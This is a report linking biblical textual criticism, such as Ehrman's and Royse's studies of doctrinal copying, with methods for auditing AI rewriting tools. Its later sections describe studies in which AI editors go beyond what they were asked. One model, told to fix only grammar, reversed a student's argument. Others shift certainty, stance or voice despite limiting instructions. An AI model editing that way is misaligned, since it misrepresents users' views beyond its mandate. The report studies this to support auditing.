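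There is also no common scale of difficulty. According to the University of Helsinki's entry, what a person finds difficult depends on their background, and editors often know little about a medieval scribe's. Two readings may also be hard in different ways. In 1 Samuel 20:30, where Saul insults his son Jonathan, the Masoretic Text has "son of a perverse, rebellious woman", and a Qumran scroll has "son of deserting maidens". Tov considers them equally difficult, the first because of its language and the second because of what it implies in context, but he admits that such judgments are very subjective.

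### Looking for scribal errors with language models

Difficulty can be measured with a language model, which can assign a probability to each word in a text, given the words around it. The word's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) gives the example of a word with 10.5 bits, whose probability is about 1 in 1,500. The measure has some basis in how people read, because they take longer over words with higher surprisal.

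Logion, a model that researchers at Princeton developed for premodern Greek, uses word probabilities to search for copying errors. For each word in a text, it calculates a score:

probability of the best alternative ÷ probability of the word in the text

The alternatives are words that differ from the existing word by one letter. If the existing word has a probability of 0.0001 and an alternative has a probability of 0.02, the score is 200, and a philologist should examine the word.

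This procedure treats an improbable word as suspicious, while the harder-reading principle often favors it. Battezzato and colleagues describe a similar tension in philology, where critics prefer the more difficult reading but also the one that better fits the author's usual style. In the formula for the odds, the author's style belongs in the prior odds, and the copyists' tendency to simplify belongs in the ratio of the two rates. Logion's score measures how well a word fits its context but, apart from the one-letter limit, doesn't account for copyists' habits.

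Logion can still find real errors. In a poem by the eleventh-century Byzantine author Michael Psellos, it flagged the word *philatē*, which a standard lexicon explained as a rare Byzantine form of *philtatē*, "dearest". The researchers checked two of the three manuscripts behind the modern edition and found the ordinary *philtatē* in both. The edition had misreported them, and its mistake had entered the lexicon as a real word.

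Logion also suggested a change to a poem in which a man describes being beaten in a church. In the manuscripts he wails *oikoi*, "at home", although he hasn't yet left. Logion proposed *oimoi*, "alas". Barbara Graziosi, one of the volume's editors, finds this convincing. She points out that some scribes wrote the Greek letters for k and m almost identically, and that *oimoi* was a literary word, which a copyist might have replaced with something more familiar. If she is right, the scribe replaced a harder word with an easier one, as the harder-reading principle predicts, and the model recovered the harder word because it suited the context.

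Individual successes don't show how often such a system is right. Brooks, Haubold and colleagues ran the first test on real copying errors in Greek in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (2024). They used Logion's score to pick 1,000 suspicious words from Psellos's works, and a philologist spent more than 100 hours checking them. He reached a firm verdict on 763 and judged 217 of these to be errors: 61 by scribes, 114 in printed editions and 42 from digitisation. The researchers added 237 random words, which they assumed to be correct, and measured how well different systems separated the errors from the rest.

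Their main measure is the chance that a system ranks a random error above a random correct word, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0.51 and GPT-4 scored 0.57. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are little guide to current models. The best system was a version of ELECTRA, a type of model that learns to recognise words another model has substituted. It scored 0.75 on digitisation errors and 0.71 on print errors, but only 0.59 on scribal errors.

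ELECTRA is trained on text in which some words have been replaced, often with plausible alternatives, so it learns that a word can fit its context and still be wrong. Brooks and colleagues note that it sometimes favors the harder reading, whereas systems that rely on word probabilities favor the easier one. But this gave ELECTRA little measurable advantage on scribal errors. The best system based on word probabilities scored 0.57, and the 0.02 difference between the two could easily be due to chance because the test included only 61 errors.

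The study didn't test the harder-reading principle, and its data aren't suited to testing it. The philologist saw mainly words that Logion had flagged as improbable. If a scribe had replaced a difficult word with a common one that fitted the sentence, the new word would usually have scored low, and the philologist would not have seen it. He also had no exemplar to confirm his judgments about the scribal errors, and Brooks and colleagues call those labels preliminary.

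Graziosi writes that AI tools "tend to abhor the lectio difficilior". She worries that if scholars trust these tools too much, and developers train new models on the texts the tools have "restored", the unusual wording of the past could gradually disappear from the record.

### When the draft survives

An auditor who has the draft already knows which reading is older, but can still use the harder-reading principle to predict how the rewrite will differ. If AI editors simplify as copyists do, the rewrite should be smoother than the draft. A change that shifts the text's stance and also makes it less smooth doesn't fit this prediction, so it needs another explanation.

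Suppose the tool had changed the resident's sentence to "The city should, in the view of some residents, have closed the coal plant years ago." The new phrase interrupts the sentence and attributes her claim to other people. A preference for smooth prose can't explain that. The operator may have told the tool to attribute opinions, or the developer may have trained the model not to assert disputed claims. The next step would be to check whether the tool edits posts defending the plant in the same way.

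An auditor can also apply the idea to a whole set of changes. In the invented audit, 1,380 changes favored neither side and 78 favored side A. If 10% of the neutral changes made the text harder to read, and the changes towards A came from the same general habit, about 8 of the 78 should have made it harder too. If the auditor found 31, the habit would not explain so many, and those 31 would be a good place to start looking for the cause.

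Finding only 8 would not show that the tool is free of ideological edits, however, because such edits can also make a text smoother. "May be affecting", for example, is bland and easy to read. When the easier reading is also the ideologically convenient one, as in Genesis 2:2, a critic who lacks the exemplar has two reasons to think it is the later reading. To the auditor, though, such an edit looks like ordinary polishing. The auditor therefore has to include smoother changes when counting one-sided changes.

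A language model used to measure smoothness may have been trained in a way that makes one side's vocabulary more probable. Moving a text towards that side will then look like an improvement in readability. Suppose a model gives "undocumented" a probability of 0.20 before the word "immigrants" in some sentence, and "illegal" 0.05. Replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" lowers the surprisal by 2 bits and appears to make the sentence easier to read. A model with the opposite probabilities would give the opposite result.

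The problem is worst when the auditor uses the same model that made the edits. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026) explains that machine-generated text tends to have low surprisal because its words are chosen according to a model's probabilities. The model will therefore tend to rate its own changes as easy, whatever they do to the argument. *Glitter* also points out that a text can be highly predictable to a model even when people can't understand it at all. The study concerns administrative documents, whose stock phrases are familiar to a model but may mean nothing to the recipient.

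Using a different model makes the measure less circular, though two models trained on similar text may have the same preferences. The newest model is not necessarily the best choice. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that surprisal tended to account for reading ease better than the other measures it tested, but it also cites evidence that, among recent models, those that predict text better are worse at predicting how people read it.

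Older readability formulas don't depend on the model's preferences, but they are crude. The Flesch Reading Ease score, from 1948, uses only the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. "Undocumented" has two more syllables than "illegal", so replacing "illegal" with it in a twenty-word sentence lowers the score by about 8.5 points. The lower score rates the sentence as harder, even for readers who use the word every day. When the measures disagree, the auditor can ask people from both sides which version is easier to read, and leave the change unclassified if those people also disagree.

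### When the draft is lost

The principle returns to its original use when the text from before the AI rewrite no longer exists. Suppose the resident has deleted her draft, and two undated copies of her complaint are circulating online, one with "is poisoning" and the other with "may be affecting".

The traditional rules may give the wrong answer about which copy is older. Griesbach preferred the less emphatic reading because he thought educated scribes liked to add emphasis. By his rule, "may be affecting" would be the original and "is poisoning" the edit. But an auditor who suspects a particular AI tool can test it by having it rewrite a hundred posts with strong claims and a hundred with cautious ones. If it weakens 30 of the strong claims and strengthens 3 of the cautious ones, the odds are 10 to 1 that "is poisoning" came first, provided that nothing else favors either reading. The auditor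 doesn't have to decide which reading is harder, because the test measures how often the tool makes each kind of change.

If one copy is a direct rewrite of the other, every change went in the same direction, so the auditor can combine the evidence from all the differences. Suppose three differences each favor the first copy as the original by 8 to 1, and a fourth favors the second by 8 to 1. If the differences are independent, the combined odds are 8 × 8 × 8 ÷ 8, or 64 to 1, in favor of the first copy. Changes in the same text are rarely fully independent, so the true odds will usually be less extreme.

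The inference also depends on how the copies were made. Both may be rewrites of the lost draft, in which case neither is the original and each may preserve some of the draft's wording. A person may also have revised the AI version and made it rougher again. The measured rates apply only to the model and instructions that the auditor tested, which may differ from those that produced the text.

When only one version survives, the auditor has no variants to compare and would have to search the text for suspicious words, as Logion does. That method is poorly suited to AI edits because it flags words that are improbable in context, and an AI editor tends to choose probable ones. In the resident's complaint, "poisoning" could well score as more suspicious than the phrase that replaced it.

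## Manuscript evidence for ideological copying

After deciding which of two readings is older, a critic asks why someone changed it. New Testament scholars have disagreed for more than a century about how often the reason was doctrine. They have reached opposite conclusions from the same manuscripts, largely because they counted different things. Someone auditing an AI editor could easily go wrong in the same ways.

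### Hort's denial

Fenton John Anthony Hort and Brooke Foss Westcott published a landmark edition of the Greek New Testament in 1881. Hort wrote that even the New Testament's many spurious readings showed "no signs of deliberate falsification of the text for dogmatic purposes". The historian Bart Ehrman, who later made the best-known case against this view, notes that Hort allowed one exception, Marcion, a second-century teacher whom other Christians condemned as a heretic. Hort attributed other variants that looked doctrinal to careless or lax scribes rather than malice.

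Hort was therefore denying that scribes meant to falsify the text. Careless scribes can still produce changes that lean one way, because someone who half remembers a verse will tend to write it as his own church recites it. But critics treated the whole question as settled, and Ehrman recalls that almost everyone after Hort agreed with Hort's view. In 1925 A. Bludau examined the ancient charge that heretics had tampered with Scripture. He found that it often concerned how they interpreted a passage, not how they copied it. He also thought too many people watched over the making of manuscripts for anyone to falsify them easily.

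### Anti-Jewish readings in Codex Bezae

Eldon Jay Epp challenged Hort in 1966 with a study of Codex Bezae, a fifth-century manuscript with Greek and Latin on facing pages. Its version of Acts, the biblical book about the first Christians, is about 8.5% longer than the version most editors prefer, which is found in Codex Vaticanus and related manuscripts.

Epp set out more than sixty passages, most of them with the two versions side by side. He argued that in Bezae, Jewish leaders bear more of the blame for Jesus's death and treat the apostles worse, and Judaism matters less to the early church. Ehrman says about 40% of the manuscript's variants in Acts point towards an anti-Jewish bias. Epp concluded that the theological motive was hardly open to question. Ehrman infers that the scribe, or the tradition behind him, was anti-Jewish, but he notes that Epp did not draw this conclusion.

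How far the text leans depends on what the other 60% of the variants do. If they are all neutral, it leans heavily against Jews, but if half of them soften the criticism of Jews, the split is 40 to 30 and the lean is slight. The 40% figure also depends on who labels the variants. J. C. O'Neill, who reviewed *The Theological Tendency of Codex Bezae Cantabrigiensis in Acts* for the journal *New Blackfriars*, thought Epp had perhaps added two passages to the list of anti-Jewish variants that scholars already accepted. Epp knew which version he thought was altered and what he expected to find in it, so his labelling was not blind.

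Epp also had to assume that Bezae's version was the later one. In Acts 3:17 Peter tells a crowd in Jerusalem that they acted in ignorance when they had Jesus killed. Bezae's version explicitly calls what they did evil, and Epp read this as an addition stressing their guilt. Jenny Heimerdinger points out that his interpretation follows from the assumption about dates. If Bezae had the older wording, the same variant would be evidence that someone removed an accusation. O'Neill, too, wanted scholars to ask why Vaticanus is short as well as why Bezae is long. He was almost certain that a single editor had produced the shorter type of text.

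O'Neill's main objection applies even if Epp was right about the order. The Vaticanus version of Acts already blames the Jews for much of Jesus's death, already shows Christianity breaking away from Judaism and already presents the apostles as persecuted heroes. Scribes who merely liked to explain things and add some color would strengthen whatever was there. The result would be a more anti-Jewish text, even if none of them had any particular feeling about Jews. C. K. Barrett reappraised the evidence in 1979, in an essay called *Is There a Theological Tendency in Codex Bezae?*

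O'Neill's objection rests on the difference between amplifying a tendency and inserting one. An example with invented numbers shows why we cannot tell from Acts alone which happened. On a scale from 0 (very friendly to Judaism) to 1 (very hostile), with 0.50 as neutral, the original Acts stands at 0.70. An amplifying editor pushes every text a fifth further from neutral, so Acts moves to 0.74. A biased editor makes every text more hostile by 0.04, so Acts also moves to 0.74. But if a friendly text starts at 0.30, the amplifying editor moves it to 0.26 and the biased editor moves it to 0.34. In the formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues use for AI rewriting, the amplifying editor has an *m* of 1.2, which increases distances from the neutral point, whereas most of their examples would shrink them.

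We can't see how the scribe of Codex Bezae would have copied a book friendlier to Jews, but Acts has some friendly passages, such as the one in which the Pharisee Gamaliel persuades the Jewish council not to kill the apostles. If Bezae also makes Gamaliel wiser and kinder, amplification is the better explanation for its changes than hostility to Jews. An AI tool may also amplify what a draft says, especially when users ask it to make a post more engaging, which is another reason to test it on drafts from both sides.

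### Ehrman's case for doctrinal changes

Few scholars applied Epp's approach to other manuscripts, because few others have a text as distinctive as Bezae's. In *The Orthodox Corruption of Scripture* (1993), Ehrman instead searched the whole tradition for changes connected with one set of disputes. When he described the plan in the late 1980s, his teacher Bruce Metzger, a leading textual critic, replied that it "should be a thin volume", but the book came to more than 300 pages.

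The disputes concerned who Jesus was. Adoptionists believed he was a man whom God adopted as his son. Separationists distinguished the man Jesus from the divine Christ, who entered him at his baptism and left him before he died. Docetists thought he only seemed to be human. Ehrman calls the opponents of these groups "proto-orthodox", because their views later became official. In his account, proto-orthodox scribes were sure that the biblical writers had agreed with them, and sometimes altered the wording so that nobody could read it otherwise. A scribe who did this could have believed he was making the meaning clearer, so Ehrman's thesis doesn't require the malice that Hort ruled out.

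One of Ehrman's main examples is Luke 3:22, where a voice from heaven speaks at Jesus's baptism. In nearly all Greek manuscripts, the voice says, "You are my beloved Son, in you I am well pleased." Only one, Codex Bezae, has "You are my Son, today I have begotten you," a quotation from Psalm 2. Ehrman explains in *The Oldest View of Christ Found in Only One Greek Manuscript* that the word "today" suggests Jesus became God's son at that moment, as adoptionists believed.

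Ehrman thinks "today I have begotten you" is the original reading, although only one manuscript has it and hundreds have the other. The early church writers he lists lived in places from Palestine to Spain, and all of them quote the verse with these words. Most wrote before the surviving manuscripts were made, so they used older copies. Ehrman also considers which reading a scribe would have preferred and which the author was more likely to write. A proto-orthodox scribe had a reason to remove "today I have begotten you" and no obvious reason to introduce it.

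This is a good argument about which reading came first but a weaker one about motive, because the common reading in Luke is also what the voice says in Mark's Gospel. A scribe who knew Mark might have written the familiar words without thinking about adoptionism. Scribes fairly often made one Gospel match another. Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Scribal Harmonisation as clue to Religious Identity* (2019) counts eight places in one papyrus, P45, where a reading found in no other manuscript does this.

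The odds formula for hard and easy readings also applies to motives. Suppose a scribe worried about adoptionism would make this change 30 times in 100, and a scribe who simply knew Mark well would make it 20 times in 100. The variant then favors the doctrinal explanation by only 3:2. If the critic initially thought one scribe in ten had such worries, the variant raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:6. A better test would compare this verse with places where Luke and Mark differ on points that don't affect doctrine. If scribes brought Luke into line with Mark more often where doctrine was involved, ordinary harmonization would not explain the difference.

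In Mark 15:34, scholars disagree even about which wording came first. In most manuscripts Jesus cries from the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?" In a few he asks why God has mocked him. Ehrman argues that proto-orthodox scribes replaced "forsaken" with "mocked" because separationists could use "forsaken" as evidence that the divine Christ had just left the man Jesus. Rodgers (2006), in *Beware of the scribes*, a review of one of Ehrman's later books, argues that Mark himself wrote "mocked", combining Psalm 22 on being forsaken with Psalm 69 on being mocked. In his view, later scribes wrote "forsaken" because they knew it from Psalm 22 and Matthew's Gospel.

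The traditional rules conflict here. One favors the reading that doesn't match a parallel passage, which is "mocked", while another favors the reading that was more awkward for the church, which is "forsaken". In Rodgers's view, there was no doctrinal change.

A third case, Hebrews 2:9, may be a simple slip. Most manuscripts say that Jesus died "by the grace of God", and a few say "apart from God". The Greek words for "by grace" and "apart from", *chariti* and *chōris*, look and sound somewhat alike. Ehrman argues that scribes changed the awkward "apart from God" for doctrinal reasons, but Rodgers points out that Ehrman also admits a scribe could have confused the two words.

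### Several hundred among hundreds of thousands

Ehrman bases his case on many verses. He says that theological controversy clearly produced several hundred variants, out of hundreds of thousands in the manuscripts, and that the scribes' tendencies were uniformly proto-orthodox. If 300 of 300,000 variants were doctrinal, for example, the rate would be one in a thousand.

With a total that large, chance alone could produce many suggestive examples. Suppose that scribes made 300,000 changes with no doctrinal aim, and that one in 500 happened to affect what a verse implies about Christ. That makes 600 changes, of which about 300 would favor the orthodox side. A scholar who collected only those 300 could fill a book with them, even though the scribes had no bias. To show bias, the scholar would also have to count the changes that favor the other side and find that there were fewer of them.

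The direction of the changes, which Ehrman claims is uniform, therefore matters more than their number. If 300 changes favored the orthodox side and only 30 went against it, chance could not explain the difference. But part of the uniformity may come from how critics decide which reading is older. Since Griesbach, they have suspected that readings supporting orthodox teaching are later than their rivals. A critic who applies this rule will find that scribes changed texts in an orthodox direction, because the rule already assumes it.

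The surviving manuscripts may also be a skewed sample. Ehrman himself remarks that the winners of these disputes preserved the texts as well as writing the history. If adoptionist scribes altered their copies in the opposite direction, later Christians had little reason to recopy them. An auditor has a similar problem with published examples of AI edits, because people share the rewrites that annoyed them and delete the rest. The auditor can avoid this by collecting every output from a planned set of drafts.

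### Temptations that scribes resisted

Another way to test the thesis is to look for places where a believer had a reason to change the text but left it alone. Rodgers did this with Irenaeus, a late second-century bishop who wrote against heretics and so had an interest in wording that helped his case. Rodgers checked the passages where Ehrman suspects an orthodox change and found that Irenaeus repeatedly used the reading less useful to his own side. Rodgers finds the same fidelity in two other early writers, Tertullian and Origen.

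This evidence is valuable because it comes from a search for changes that didn't happen, but it has limits. Rodgers gives no count in the review, so readers can't tell how often Irenaeus used the more helpful reading instead. Irenaeus was also an author quoting Scripture, so his practice doesn't show what anonymous copyists did. If he knew the less orthodox readings, they were in circulation early, which supports Ehrman's claim that they are older.

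The quotations of Luke 3:22 likewise both support and weaken Ehrman's argument. They are his best evidence that "today I have begotten you" is the older reading. But if church writers from Palestine to Spain could quote those words without embarrassment, it is less obvious that the words would have embarrassed a scribe.

Tommy Wasserman re-examined Ehrman's thesis in *Misquoting manuscripts?* (2012). *On Byzantine-Priority Theory*, which cites Wasserman's study among others, argues more broadly that scribes left many hundreds of places alone where one might have expected them to clarify the text or protect orthodox teaching. In Mark 15:34, for example, whatever explains the variant "mocked", almost all manuscripts kept "forsaken", the word that separationists liked.

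An audit needs to count how many claims on each side the tool could have softened and how many it left alone, as it does for deleted arguments.

### Ordinary copying habits

Other scholars first collected all of a scribe's changes, then asked how many were doctrinal. As a doctoral student, Juan Hernández wanted to look for theological changes in the Book of Revelation, inspired by Epp and Ehrman. Then he read James Royse's 1981 dissertation, which catalogued all the singular readings in six early papyri, and decided to do the same for three major manuscripts of Revelation. He found a few readings that bear on the nature of Christ in two of the manuscripts and none in the third.

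Royse had found even fewer. According to Evangelical Textual Criticism's reports of a 2008 panel on his work, he found theological purpose in only one of the six papyri, P72, which contains the letters of Peter and Jude. Three of its readings seem to reflect the scribe's belief that Christ was fully God. P72 was copied late by the standards of the early papyri. Royse tentatively suggested that doctrinal changes may have begun only around the year 300, when most other variants already existed. Kim Haines-Eitzen, who also spoke on the panel, thought such changes began earlier but agreed that the question needs more research.

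Three of the 1,125 singular readings in Royse's study were doctrinal, or about three in a thousand. Ehrman's "several hundred" among hundreds of thousands is roughly one in a thousand. The two figures measure different things, but both imply that doctrinal changes were rare. Royse and Ehrman disagree more about when such changes began and how much they matter.

Studies of singular readings also have a limitation, which Peter Head raised on the same panel. A singular reading had, by definition, no effect on later copies. If readers liked a scribe's doctrinal change, other scribes copied it, and it was no longer singular. Royse's method therefore tends to miss the changes that interest Ehrman. An audit of several AI editors would have the same problem if it counted only the changes peculiar to each. If all the tools replaced "is poisoning" with "may be affecting", the audit would miss that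 change, although it might be the most important one.

The studies are more informative about ordinary changes, and they have undermined one of the field's oldest rules. Griesbach's first rule was to prefer the shorter reading, because scribes were more likely to add words than to omit them. In Royse's six papyri, the scribes omitted text 337 times and added text 130 times. *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* (Head, 2004) also reports more omissions than additions in the early fragments of John's Gospel.

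The largest of these studies with results available for this report is Wilson's (2011) *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, which covers 4,200 singular readings from 33 chapters of the New Testament. Of these, 1,712 were omissions and 1,088 were additions, a split of 61% to 39%. Omissions outnumbered additions in every part of the New Testament, with their share ranging from 57% in Mark to 68% in Luke. Wilson (2026) has since published a book of the same title that analyses more than ten thousand readings.

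Some critics think this evidence doesn't count against Griesbach's rule as he stated it. He made exceptions for short omissions and for cases where a scribe's eye skipped from one word to a similar one, and Dirk Jongkind argues that most of the omissions Royse found fall under them. Wilson answers that omissions of one or two words make up 81% of the total in his own data, so the exception for short omissions would cover most of them. Royse replied that modern editors have generally used the rule without the exceptions, so that is the version to test.

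Barbara Aland raised the different objection that singular readings are only a small part of what a papyrus contains. She preferred to compare each papyrus with a modern critical edition of the New Testament. Wilson replies that the editors of that edition favored shorter readings, so a scribe who omitted words would look more accurate than he was. An auditor would make the same mistake by measuring an AI editor against "neutral" reference texts written by another AI, which may share the editor's bias.

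Ordinary omissions bear on doctrinal arguments. Some manuscripts lack the phrase "Son of God" in the first verse of Mark. The phrase can be as short as two words in Greek, and among two-word changes Wilson counted 246 omissions and 167 additions. Based on those counts alone, the odds are about 3 to 2 that a scribe dropped the phrase rather than added it. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't depend on anyone's theology, and a critic should take it into account before turning to motives.

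In Wilson's data, a skip of the eye between words with similar beginnings or endings could account for 27% of the one-word omissions and 74% of those of eight words or more. The longer omissions are therefore more likely to be accidental, although they look more deliberate and a suspicious reader would notice them first. Omissions by AI editors can have different mechanical causes, such as a request for a shorter text.

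Wilson's results also bear on the harder-reading principle, since scribes made the text easier in only about 1% or less of the singular readings in five studies. The smoothing often came from correctors who checked the text afterwards. Among the singular readings that correctors later changed, Wilson classed 145 as nonsense, 142 as harder than the original in sense or style, and 18 as easier in style. A scribe and a corrector could therefore have opposite habits on the same page, and a critic who treated the finished manuscript as the work of one scribe would misjudge both.

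Royse also distinguishes copying from editing. He points out that Matthew and Luke, if they used Mark as a source, generally expanded it, while the scribes who later copied their Gospels tended to shorten them. By this measure, the extra 8.5% of text in Bezae's Acts looks more like the work of an editor than a series of copying errors. AI rewriting is also closer to editing, so an auditor can't use the figures from papyri as a baseline and has to measure what the tool does to neutral texts instead.

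### Direct copies and the people who ordered them

Farnes studied copies whose exemplars survive, and he writes in Logos that he found no example of intentional corruption for theological reasons. None of the scribes added more words than they lost, although some neither added nor lost any. Farnes advises critics not to use length at all when choosing between readings.

These copies come too late to refute Ehrman. The oldest direct copy of the Greek New Testament dates from the ninth century, about six hundred years after the controversies he studied. The samples are also small for such a rare kind of change. Camillus Venetus, the most accurate of the scribes, made about nine changes in the passages that Farnes compared. Even if a quarter of the changes Venetus usually made had been doctrinal, there would be about a one in thirteen chance that a sample of nine contained none. To have a 95%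 chance of catching a kind of change that occurs once in a thousand variants, a researcher would need about 3,000 variants, which an auditor can get from an AI editor in an afternoon.

Venetus's copy also shows that counting only singular readings can underestimate a scribe's errors. Without the exemplar, this method would have given Farnes less than half of Venetus's true error rate, partly because scribes tend to make the same mistakes. When a slip by Venetus happened to match a reading in another manuscript, it was no longer singular, and Farnes would have counted it as faithful copying.

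The clearest deliberate changes that Farnes found replaced old Latin wording with that of the Vulgate, the standard Latin Bible of the scribes' time, and had nothing to do with doctrine. These changes appear in two manuscripts copied directly from Codex Claromontanus, a fifth-century manuscript of Paul's letters in Greek and Latin. The scribes knew little Greek, and they copied the Greek passages he examined without adding or omitting a word, though they sometimes wrote words that don't exist. They knew Latin much better, and there they repeatedly changed the wording.

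A collation of the Latin would show a strong and consistent lean towards the Vulgate. The full list of variants shows that the scribes were updating everything, but someone who looked only at the verses where the Vulgate differs on a point of theology might well conclude that they had changed their doctrine. An AI editor that follows a style guide can produce the same pattern. If the guide requires "undocumented immigrant", the tool will substitute that term in every text, along with making hundreds of changes to hyphens and capital letters. The change of term may still favor one side, and it belongs in the count, but the auditor would look for its cause in the guide.

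The person responsible for a change may therefore not be the one who wrote it down. Farnes had inferred a patron's instructions from habits shared by the two scribes of Codex Sangermanensis. Venetus also worked on commission, for Cardinal Francisco de Mendoza. Farnes now advises critics to consider the patron first, then readers, and the scribe last. He agrees with Barbara Aland that scribes would have had no authority to change the text. Michael Holmes and Larry Hurtado attribute most intentional changes to readers, who wrote improvements into the copies they used. A later scribe could then mistake these for part of the text.

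If they are right, Ehrman may have identified real doctrinal changes but blamed the wrong people for them. An auditor could make the same mistake with a published text that someone has run through an AI tool. The model may have softened a claim by default, the operator may have asked for softer claims in the system prompt (the modern counterpart of the patron's orders), or the user may have softened it by hand afterwards. The auditor has to take the output directly from the tool to rule out the user's edits, and can then rerun the tool without the operator's instructions to separate the operator's influence from the model's.

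## Changes AI editors make to any text

An AI tool that softens a post about abortion may soften a post about bus timetables just as much. Before treating the edit to the abortion post as a sign of political bias, an auditor has to know the tool's baseline drift, which is the set of changes it makes to any text. Several experiments published in 2026 showed that this drift is large and runs in consistent directions, even when users ask for only light edits.

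### Student essays and their authors' own revisions

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, and each student revised their first draft after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues compared these revisions with AI edits by giving the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with five kinds of instruction: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

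The researchers converted every version into an embedding and plotted the embeddings on a map that places essays with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in a common direction, to a part of the map that contained none of the students' own essays. Instructions to complete or expand the essays caused the largest shifts, but instructions to correct only the grammar or make minimal edits also caused large ones.

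In the students' own revisions, the use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31–56% and used 40–87% more adjectives. When asked for a general revision, they also used more emotional words, both positive (up 37–54%) and negative (up 24–38%).

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently". In a collation, the reversed reason and the new condition would count as changes in favor of the cars, while the loss of "perhaps" makes the objection firmer. The edit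 also weakens the argument, because it gives the cars' benefits as a reason to wait.

The grammar instruction came with the expert's comments, some of which concerned content and may have led the models to change the argument. But the comments can't explain the whole effect, since the emotional shifts were larger without them. The students received the same comments and could change anything, yet they changed less.

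People may also edit their own work more gently than someone else's. A study of draft translations, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), avoids this problem because the human editors and the models both corrected drafts by other people. The human editors changed 52.2% of the segments, and the models changed 87–99%.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude from reading examples that the models pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The embedding map can't confirm this, because embeddings reflect style as well as opinion. If a model made every essay more formal, all the essays would move the same way on the map, whichever side they took.

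The researchers also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini as they wished. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access to it. The increase is relative, so a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%.

This result is weaker evidence of cause than random assignment would normally provide, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the model, and 28 of the 55 generated little or none of their text with it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The finding is also more about drafting than editing, since the heavy users had the model write much of the essay.

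### How rewriting changes certainty

An auditor who finds "may be affecting" in place of "is poisoning" needs to know how often the tool weakens claims in ordinary text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. They had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the human consensus better than the average individual rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

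When the five main models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them. Across the tasks, most of the models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. The results for larger and newer models are less uniform:

| Model | News rewrites: more certain | News rewrites: less certain | Radiology paraphrases: more certain | Radiology paraphrases: less certain |
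|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

When GPT-5.4 turned scientific findings into news, it weakened them twice as often as it strengthened them, but it mostly strengthened the radiology sentences it changed. An auditor therefore can't measure a baseline on one kind of text and apply it to another. To judge the edit to the resident's complaint, the auditor would need to know what the tool does to other local complaints.

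Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they rate as true. They asked the models about each scientific claim and compared the answers with the direction of the change in certainty, but found no meaningful correlation. A tool can thus raise certainty consistently without favoring the claims it rates as true. The test covered only scientific findings, so political claims might give a different result.

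### Instructions that limit the changes

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested how much it helps to ask a tool to respect the user's style. He gave 300 personal stories, including oral histories and Reddit posts, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three different requests: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

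When the models were asked simply to improve a text, each of the 13 features he measured shifted in the same direction across all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. In a separate analysis, causal words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer and abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. Asking the models to rewrite the text instead had almost the same effect on the 13 features.

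The voice-preserving request reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, mostly without altering their direction. Van Nuenen suggests that it may have curbed additions more than removals. The increases in emotional words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", shrank by only 10–15%. Contractions are an exception, since on average they stopped declining.

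Removals can harm an argument more than additions. The resident wants the plant closed *because* it is poisoning people, and a rewrite that drops the connection turns her argument into a demand and a separate remark about health. Causal words still declined when the AI was asked to preserve the writer's voice.

An instruction can also make a model's changes balance out overall while leaving individual texts distorted. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it. An auditor who measured only the net shift would miss these changes.

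*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, suggests that part of the difficulty may be that users state a goal without listing the permitted edits. Computer code allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant a bug and know the smallest change that fixes it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 programming problems and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more than necessary. Telling the models to preserve the original code cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on the paper's scale, and the models also fixed slightly more bugs.

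### Losses from longer documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models editing tasks on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every task could be reversed. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by expense type and then, in a new session, merge them back into date order. A perfect editor would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without defining a good edit. They put each document through ten round trips, or 20 edits.

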